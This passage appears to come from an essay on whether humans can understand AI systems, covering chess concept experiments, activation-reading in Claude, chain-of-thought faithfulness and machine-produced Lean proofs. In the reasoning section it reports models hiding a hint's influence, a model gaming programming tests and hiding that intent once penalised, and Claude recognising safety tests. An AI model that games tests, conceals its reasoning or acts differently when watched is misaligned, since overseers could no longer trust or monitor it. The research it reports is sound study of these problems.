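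The optimists' argument also has a gap, because a network's success on new cases shows that it uses regularities but not that people could follow a short description of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, but they point out that zipping a computer file doesn't help anybody understand it.

They add that whether an explanation is good depends on the concepts its reader already has. People can learn new concepts, as the grandmasters may have done, so being puzzled by a concept doesn't show that it is alien.

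A better sign of a limit would be a concept that other machines learn easily but people can't learn after long, serious effort. In the chess experiment, an earlier version of AlphaZero learned all 13 concepts, while the grandmasters failed to improve on five. Those five are weak candidates, because each grandmaster had limited time to study and only about four puzzles per concept before the lessons and four after. With so few puzzles, a score that drops from two to one could be bad luck. Schut and colleagues suggest giving players more time and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies. If players still couldn't learn some of the concepts, there would be more reason to suspect a limit.

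The experiment can't show how common teachable concepts are, either. Many of the candidates the researchers eliminated were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. But the researchers also looked only for concepts with a simple mathematical form, then discarded any that the pupil program couldn't learn, so the grandmasters may never have seen AlphaZero's hardest ideas.

Almost all the evidence so far is about concepts that nobody had taught yet, and it shows that some of them are probably teachable. No experiment has identified a concept that people cannot learn, but none has been long or broad enough to suggest that no such concepts exist.

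### Reading a language model's unspoken words

With language models, researchers have concentrated on finding which concepts are active while a model works. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) presented a method for doing this with Claude, the family of models made by the AI company Anthropic.

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens, many of which are whole words. Its activations pass through a series of layers, and the last layer determines the next token. The researchers calculated how a tiny change in the activations *h* at an earlier layer would change the final activations, both at that point in the text and later on. They averaged this over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers, *J*. The model already contains a table, *W*, that turns final activations into a score for each token. Leaving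 out an adjustment for scale, the scores for an earlier layer are then

*W J h*

The highest-scoring words are the ones those activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce at some point. Averaging over many texts captures what an activation generally means, rather than its effect in one sentence.

When Claude completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the method revealed the word "spider" in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations corresponding to "spider" with the part for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In a calculation of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 ranked highest in successive layers, before the answer, 49.

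The swap matters because an explanation can predict a system's answers and still be wrong about how the system gets them. For example, one program might sum the whole numbers from 1 to 100 by adding them in turn, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both get 5,050, so nobody could tell from the answer which method a program used. Changing an intermediate step and correctly predicting what happens next is much better evidence that the system uses that step.

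In 50 questions like the one about the spider, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in the smallest model tested and 70% in two larger ones. In another test, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in various questions. For example, replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The method often finds steps that the model uses, but it also misses many.

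The researchers compare these readable activations with the global workspace, which in one theory is the small part of the brain's activity that is available for speech and deliberate reasoning. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache say that they discussed the work several times with one of the researchers while it was in progress, and that the work changed partly in response to their questions.

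### How much of a model can people explain?

The readable part accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, a measure of how much they differ from one input to another. That percentage doesn't measure how much of the model people understand, because a small share of the variance can strongly affect the model's answers. When Gurnee and colleagues split the activations for a concept, the readable part contained only 6 or 7% of the variance. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

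But the method doesn't reveal everything behind a model's output. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the readable activations for "Spanish" with those for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Its ability to write Spanish evidently did not depend on the part of the activations that the method can read.

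Other measurements also show large gaps in what people can see of a model's reasoning. *J-Space* (2026) notes that an earlier Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), had already traced hidden reasoning and the planning of rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its researchers reported that their method gave them a satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic added that a person needed several hours to make sense of the results, even for prompts of a few dozen words.

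How much of a model people can explain depends on how exact the explanation has to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, while guaranteeing its safety requires a far more precise one. They add that people mostly deal with systems in which a model uses tools or works with other models. Explaining the network alone may not explain what such a system does, just as studying one bird closely may not explain how a flock turns.

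The new method can find only concepts that have a short name, because it looks for activations that correspond to tokens in the model's vocabulary. The researchers acknowledge that many important concepts take more than one token to express, and they have begun to extend the method to phrases. But a concept with no name in any human language would not show up, so the method would produce a list of familiar words whether or not the model also used alien concepts. The chess researchers could search for unfamiliar concepts because they did not begin with a list of names. Nobody has yet combined that kind of search with lessons for human experts in a field as broad as the ones language models deal with.

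### Does written reasoning show how a model reached its answer?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading that text would be the easiest way to understand the models if people could follow it and it reflected the computation that produced the answer.

Anthropic researchers tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. They looked at cases in which a model switched to the suggested answer, evidently under the hint's influence. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. In the rest, a reader would have seen a plausible argument for the answer and no sign that the hint had affected it.

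The models in that experiment could easily use the hints without writing out any steps. Later in 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried hints that a model could use only by working through several steps. The models usually wrote those steps down because they needed the text to keep track, much as people need paper for a long calculation. Written reasoning is therefore a more reliable guide to how models solve hard problems than to how they solve easy ones. But hard problems become easier as models improve. Claude worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing down 21 or 42, and a more capable model may be able to do longer calculations without writing down the steps.

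Training can also make a model's written reasoning less honest. In 2025 OpenAI researchers studied a model that cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often wrote in its reasoning that it would cheat, and a second model that read this reasoning caught much more of the cheating than one that saw only the first model's actions. When the researchers penalised the first model for writing down these intentions, it learned to leave them out but often still cheated.

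The wording of a model's reasoning can also confuse readers. In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research examined the private reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and found ordinary words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" recurring in ways that made little sense. They could not always tell whether these words had a meaning specific to the model or no meaning.

The trend has been uneven. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned at greater length, and that the amount of trial-and-error training they studied had not made models much harder to monitor. But in September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

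Looking inside a model can reveal some of what its output leaves out. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in Claude's activations during some safety tests, even when its output gave no sign that it had recognised a test. When they suppressed those activations, the model sometimes behaved worse. Anyone judging it by its output alone would have been too optimistic about how it would behave outside the test.

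None of the hidden content in these studies was hard to understand once researchers had found it. People also take a professor's hint, cheat on tests and notice when a situation is staged. Worsening readability is a reason to worry about whether people will be able to supervise these systems, but it is poor evidence that the systems use concepts people lack, because a machine's reasoning can be misleading or unreadable without such concepts.

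## Do people understand the proofs that machines now produce?

In mathematics, people can be sure that a machine is right without understanding why. AI systems now prove theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove, and other programs can check the proofs step by step. A proof contains the whole justification for its conclusion, so if people can't understand a machine's proofs, they are unlikely to understand the reasoning of a machine that acts in the wider world.

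The most famous of these statements is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. A known formula estimates how many primes there are below any number *x*. For a million, it gives about 78,627, while the true count is 78,498, an error of 129. MathWorld's *Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error never exceeds some fixed multiple of √*x* × ln *x*. Riemann himself stated it in terms of the zeta function. He proposed that, apart from some "trivial" cases, every point where this function equals zero lies on a single straight line.

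### A proof without a paper

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page statement on his website saying he believed that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* noted that he had published no version a person could read. He released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A Japanese report, Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), gives its size as 17,374,215 lines of code in 175,187 files. According to the same report, serious work began on 6 October and the breakthrough came on 15 November.

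The plan came from a proof that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. He needed to show that there were not too many points of a certain kind, so he built a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at each one. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each point, there can be at most ten points. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, a technique from calculus that doesn't work on whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude replaced differentiation with a chain of transformations called theta lifts.

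In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger thezvi quotes the one example Alpöge gave to astonish his colleagues. For a sum over primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, or a thousand lifts for a sum up to a million. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to the right starting point but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He was well prepared to keep up. In a passage reproduced in Borretti's *Re* (2026), he says that as a student he secretly planned to tackle the problem decades later and tried to learn every tool it might need.

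The Hindustan Times reported that Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He had based his account of them on a machine-written summary, and he warned that it "might make zero sense". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. He intends to understand it and write it up properly.

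This is a striking admission from a proof's author, but the proof was less than a week old when he made it, and specialists often need months to absorb a long proof by another person.

### What a computer check establishes

In Lean, the author writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks the proof, accepting a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the code. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, tells users they don't need to trust him or his tools and "only need to trust the small kernel."

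But the kernel does not check whether the theorem in the code is the one people care about. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, the blog run by Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example of how this can go wrong. Fermat's last theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3 and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers. Someone could easily forget the word "positive" when writing this in Lean. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement would be false. Lean would still accept it as a meaningful statement, although no proof of it would pass.

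A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the code required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, Lean would accept a short, valid proof of a theorem that applied to no numbers.

Buzzard's post therefore recommends four tests, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported the day after Alpöge's announcement that his proof had passed all of them:

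- The statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors.
- The code proves that statement and not another. Two independent comparison tools agreed on this.
- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

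The independent checkers matter because Lean has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with proofs, which assume standard set theory, that they can never accept a false proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that Alpöge's proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so it had not assumed the hypothesis. Con-leche accepted Alpöge's proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

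The newsletter Understanding AI points out that the proof could be wrong only if all these checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. That is better evidence than mathematicians have for most published theorems, which a few referees may have read once. The Clay Mathematics Institute will still wait to award its $1 million prize for a proof. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

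None of the checkers shows why the hypothesis is true. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to work that would explain the new ideas in the proof.

The Riemann hypothesis was also an easy case, because experts had agreed on how to state it in Lean before anyone proved it. The Hodge conjecture, another of the institute's prize problems, is much harder to state. It concerns which features of certain geometric shapes come from simpler shapes defined by equations. OpenAI's large release of machine-written mathematics in October 2026 included a proof of the conjecture for one special family of shapes. According to Xena, just stating the full conjecture in Lean currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. To be sure that a proof established the Hodge conjecture, someone would first have to understand all the definitions in that statement.

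The company Axiom recently announced that an AI system had proved the classification of the finite simple groups in Lean. The statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked all the important ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the system managed to prove the theorem. If the definition of one of the groups were wrong, the list would probably be missing a group, and the theorem would be false. This reasoning is sensible, but it means that people are relying on the machine's success, rather than a full check of the definitions, to judge whether the theorem is stated correctly.

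### Twenty-four years or 26 days

The original has 17,374,215 lines of code, and nobody is going to read them all. If we assume that a reader needs 10 seconds per line and works 8 hours a day, 250 days a year, reading them would take about 48,000 hours, or 24 working years.

But five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two much shorter proofs of the same theorems.

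| Version | Lines of code | Reading time at 10 seconds a line |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17,374,215 | about 24 working years |
| Readable edition | 299,902 | about 104 working days |
| Compact edition | 76,149 | about 26 working days |

The counts for the shorter editions leave out blank lines and comments, which the original count may include, but the compact version is still roughly 230 times shorter than the original. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, checked it with several programs and found no errors. Sutherland checked both editions against the same five theorem statements as the original, so shortening the code did not weaken what it proves.

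Most of the original length therefore had little to do with how hard the mathematics was. Alpöge wrote that his code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". On 23 November he said he had been joking when he claimed that an attempt to write the proof in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages. Newspapers had repeated the figure as a sign of how far machines had left people behind.

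Even tidy Lean code can be far longer than the proof a mathematician would write. The ratio between the two lengths is called the de Bruijn factor, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Axiom's AI agents turned the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry, into Lean. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that some 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines, or roughly 2,100 lines a page. At that rate, the compact proof of the Riemann hypothesis would correspond to only 36 pages. The rate clearly varies, because Rubinstein's account of the proof is 265 pages long and still incomplete.

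People can understand why a theorem is true even if nobody reads its formal proof. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem has 13 million lines, which nobody will read. But number theorists have understood why the theorem is true since the 1990s, when Andrew Wiles, partly with Richard Taylor, proved it in about 130 pages that built on a great deal of earlier work.

A proof may be unreadably long because it is badly explained or because no short proof exists. Theorems about proof length show that some true statements have only enormous proofs. The Riemann proof shrank quickly, which suggests that much of its length was bad explanation. Nobody yet knows how much further it can shrink, or whether the remaining 76,149 lines contain a long stretch of detail that no new idea would shorten.

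Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976, and no short proof has been found since. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken supposed that some maps needed five colours and showed that the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, they used the computer to show that a four-colouring of some smaller map could be turned into a four-colouring of the whole map. Every smaller map can be coloured with four colours, so this one can be too, which contradicts the assumption that it needed five.

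In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues cut the number of arrangements to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof-checking program could verify. But nearly 50 years after Appel and Haken, every generally accepted proof of the four-color theorem still needed a computer. The theorem may have no short proof, though somebody could still find a better idea.

People understand much of the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem. An undergraduate can learn the plan of the proof, why checking a finite list of arrangements is enough, and what the computer has to establish about each one. But nobody can explain why all 633 arrangements pass, except by saying that a computer checked them.

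### Following every step

Someone who spent 26 days reading the compact proof and agreed with every line could still fail to understand it. In *The Value of Science* (1905), the French mathematician Henri Poincaré compared such a reader to a spectator at a chess match who knows only the rules. The spectator can confirm that each move is legal but doesn't know why the players made it.

A simple theorem shows the difference between following a proof and understanding why its result is true. If you add up the odd numbers in order, starting from 1, the total is always a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. One proof supposes that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². The next odd number is 2*n* + 1, and *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)², so the pattern continues forever. Many people can follow every step and still find the pattern a little mysterious. Another proof starts with a square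 of coins, *n* along each side. The next larger square needs *n* more coins along the top, *n* down one side and 1 in the corner, which is 2*n* + 1 in all. This makes it obvious why the odd numbers produce squares, and a reader can go on to ask which numbers would produce cubes.

One test of whether people understand a proof is whether they can use its ideas elsewhere. In the Riemann case, Alpöge's proof covers a whole family of functions related to the zeta function, but extending it to the zeta functions of all number fields remains an open problem. He expects the method to work there too, given more time. A mathematician who understood the proof well should be able to say whether he is right, or where the method would fail.

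Many mathematicians care more about understanding the proof than about the result, which most of them already believed. William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal, wrote in 1994 that the fuss over the four-colour theorem came from mathematicians' desire to understand the proof and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, said in a March 2026 interview that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should require new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. According to Understanding AI, the original code is too long and rough to tell yet whether Alpöge's proof provides either.

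In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) says he tells his students that the goal is understanding, not being the first to prove something "by button pressing". He was still delighted by the news of the proof, and he looks forward to mathematicians coming to understand it together.

People have started to understand the proofs that machines produce. Before AI systems wrote most Lean code, teams usually began with a "blueprint", a map of the statements in a proof and how they depend on one another. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Alex Kontorovich designed a blueprint for the prime number theorem and had volunteers fill in its pieces. The people involved knew the plan before a computer checked anything. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians are having to start with the finished code and work out the plan from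 it. One group has published an illustrated atlas that shows which parts of the code rely on which others.

Rubinstein's 265 pages, which he wrote with help from Claude and two other AI systems, make one half of the proof fairly clear. As MathWorld summarises it, the arithmetical half shows that a weighted count of primes cannot exceed its expected value by much more than √*x* throughout certain very long ranges of *x*. The other half uses a version of an old theorem by Edmund Landau to show that if the zeta function had a zero on one side of the line, the count would have to exceed its expected value by more than that somewhere in those ranges. It doesn't, so there is no such zero, and the function's symmetry rules out zeros on the other side.

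Rubinstein explains this second half himself but takes the estimates for the first half from the Lean code. Much of the difficulty lies in the first half, but its ingredients are known mathematics. They include an inequality due to Jean-Benoît Bost and a theorem that Bruce Ferrero and Lawrence Washington proved in the 1970s. Graduate courses have covered both for years.

The mathematician Jon Keating has offered a simpler way to think about it. He compares Alpöge's approach with one that Pafnuty Chebyshev used in the nineteenth century. The number of ways to choose 10 things from 20 is

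(11 × 12 × … × 20) ÷ (1 × 2 × … × 10) = 184,756

The primes 11, 13, 17 and 19 all appear on the top, and nothing on the bottom can cancel them, so their product must divide the answer. Their product is 46,189, and 184,756 is four times that. The same reasoning works with any number *n* in place of 10, and it gives a limit on how many primes there can be between *n* and 2*n*. Alpöge's proof gives much tighter limits on sums over primes, using much more advanced methods. But a reader who knows Chebyshev's trick has some idea of what those methods are for, which they would not get from reading the 17 million lines.

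This progress took less than two weeks. AI systems provided some of the explanations, so it is hard to say how far people could have got alone. But people don't have to accept every explanation on trust, since they can compare it with code that a computer has checked.

### When the explanation is of a different proof

That comparison can fail, as it did with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof giving a machine's solution to a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

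Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the checked code does not correspond to the proof in the paper. The team's study appeared online on 6 October. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

So the theorem is probably correct, but the check doesn't show that the paper is. A mathematician could spend months learning the written proof and end up understanding an argument that may contain a mistake. This case suggests that a system could produce the believable but false explanations Yampolskiy worries about without intending to deceive anyone, because it can write a correct proof and a separate account that doesn't match it.

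The October release raises a similar problem on a larger scale. It contained 722 papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to Buzzard's post, the code for about 38 of those does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that Christer Lech posed in 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside that paper could easily think that a computer had confirmed its main result.

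Buzzard told a meeting at the Royal Society in London that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job. But in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about using AI to translate mathematics into Lean. They think a careful effort could greatly expand what mathematicians can explore, but fear that a hurried one would do "lasting damage".

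A company can have people study a machine's proof while computers check it. In August 2026, Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis at someone's request. It failed but found a related result. Anthropic says that Alpöge and another of its mathematicians, Ralph Furman, studied the work to understand it and how it related to earlier research. Meanwhile, a colleague and Claude produced a Lean version. Doing both was much easier because the result was far smaller than the one in November.

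### Human proofs that other people could not follow

Mathematicians sometimes fail to understand one another's proofs too. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, totaling about 500 pages, that he said proved the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns sums of whole numbers with no common factor, such as 5 + 27 = 32. The primes that divide these three numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30. Roughly, the conjecture is that the total is rarely much larger than this product.

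Mochizuki had spent years developing a theory with its own vocabulary, and most of the number theorists who tried to read it gave up. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing it with him and concluded that a crucial step did not follow. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified and misunderstood his theory. A journal that he edited published the papers in 2021, but the dispute continued.

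A few mathematicians say they understand Mochizuki's proof and that it works. Some of the best number theorists studied it for years and could not agree on whether a step was valid. Nobody supposes this was because he had a superhuman mind. When experts can't follow a proof, the cause may be unfamiliar language, poor explanation or a mistake, and these need to be ruled out for machine proofs too. In Alpöge's case, a computer could rule out a mistake within a day.

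A human proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. It was a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who was still revising it. At a page an hour, a mathematician could read it in about six months. According to MathWorld, a group of readers has since documented gaps in the argument and reported Lean-checked counterexamples to some of its intermediate statements. The draft was much easier to read than 17 million lines of code, which helped people find its flaws.

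Mathematicians may not fully understand even their own correct proofs. In 2020 Scholze asked Lean users to check one of his theorems because, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, nobody else knew the area well enough to be sure that his reasoning was right. Half a year later, the volunteers had confirmed the part that worried him most. Scholze wrote that he had not originally understood why the argument worked. While helping the team to formalise it, he realised that the key step turned an awkward problem about real numbers into a more manageable one about whole numbers. He and the volunteers had to work out why each piece was true before they could write the code, and mathematicians can skip that work when an AI system writes the code.
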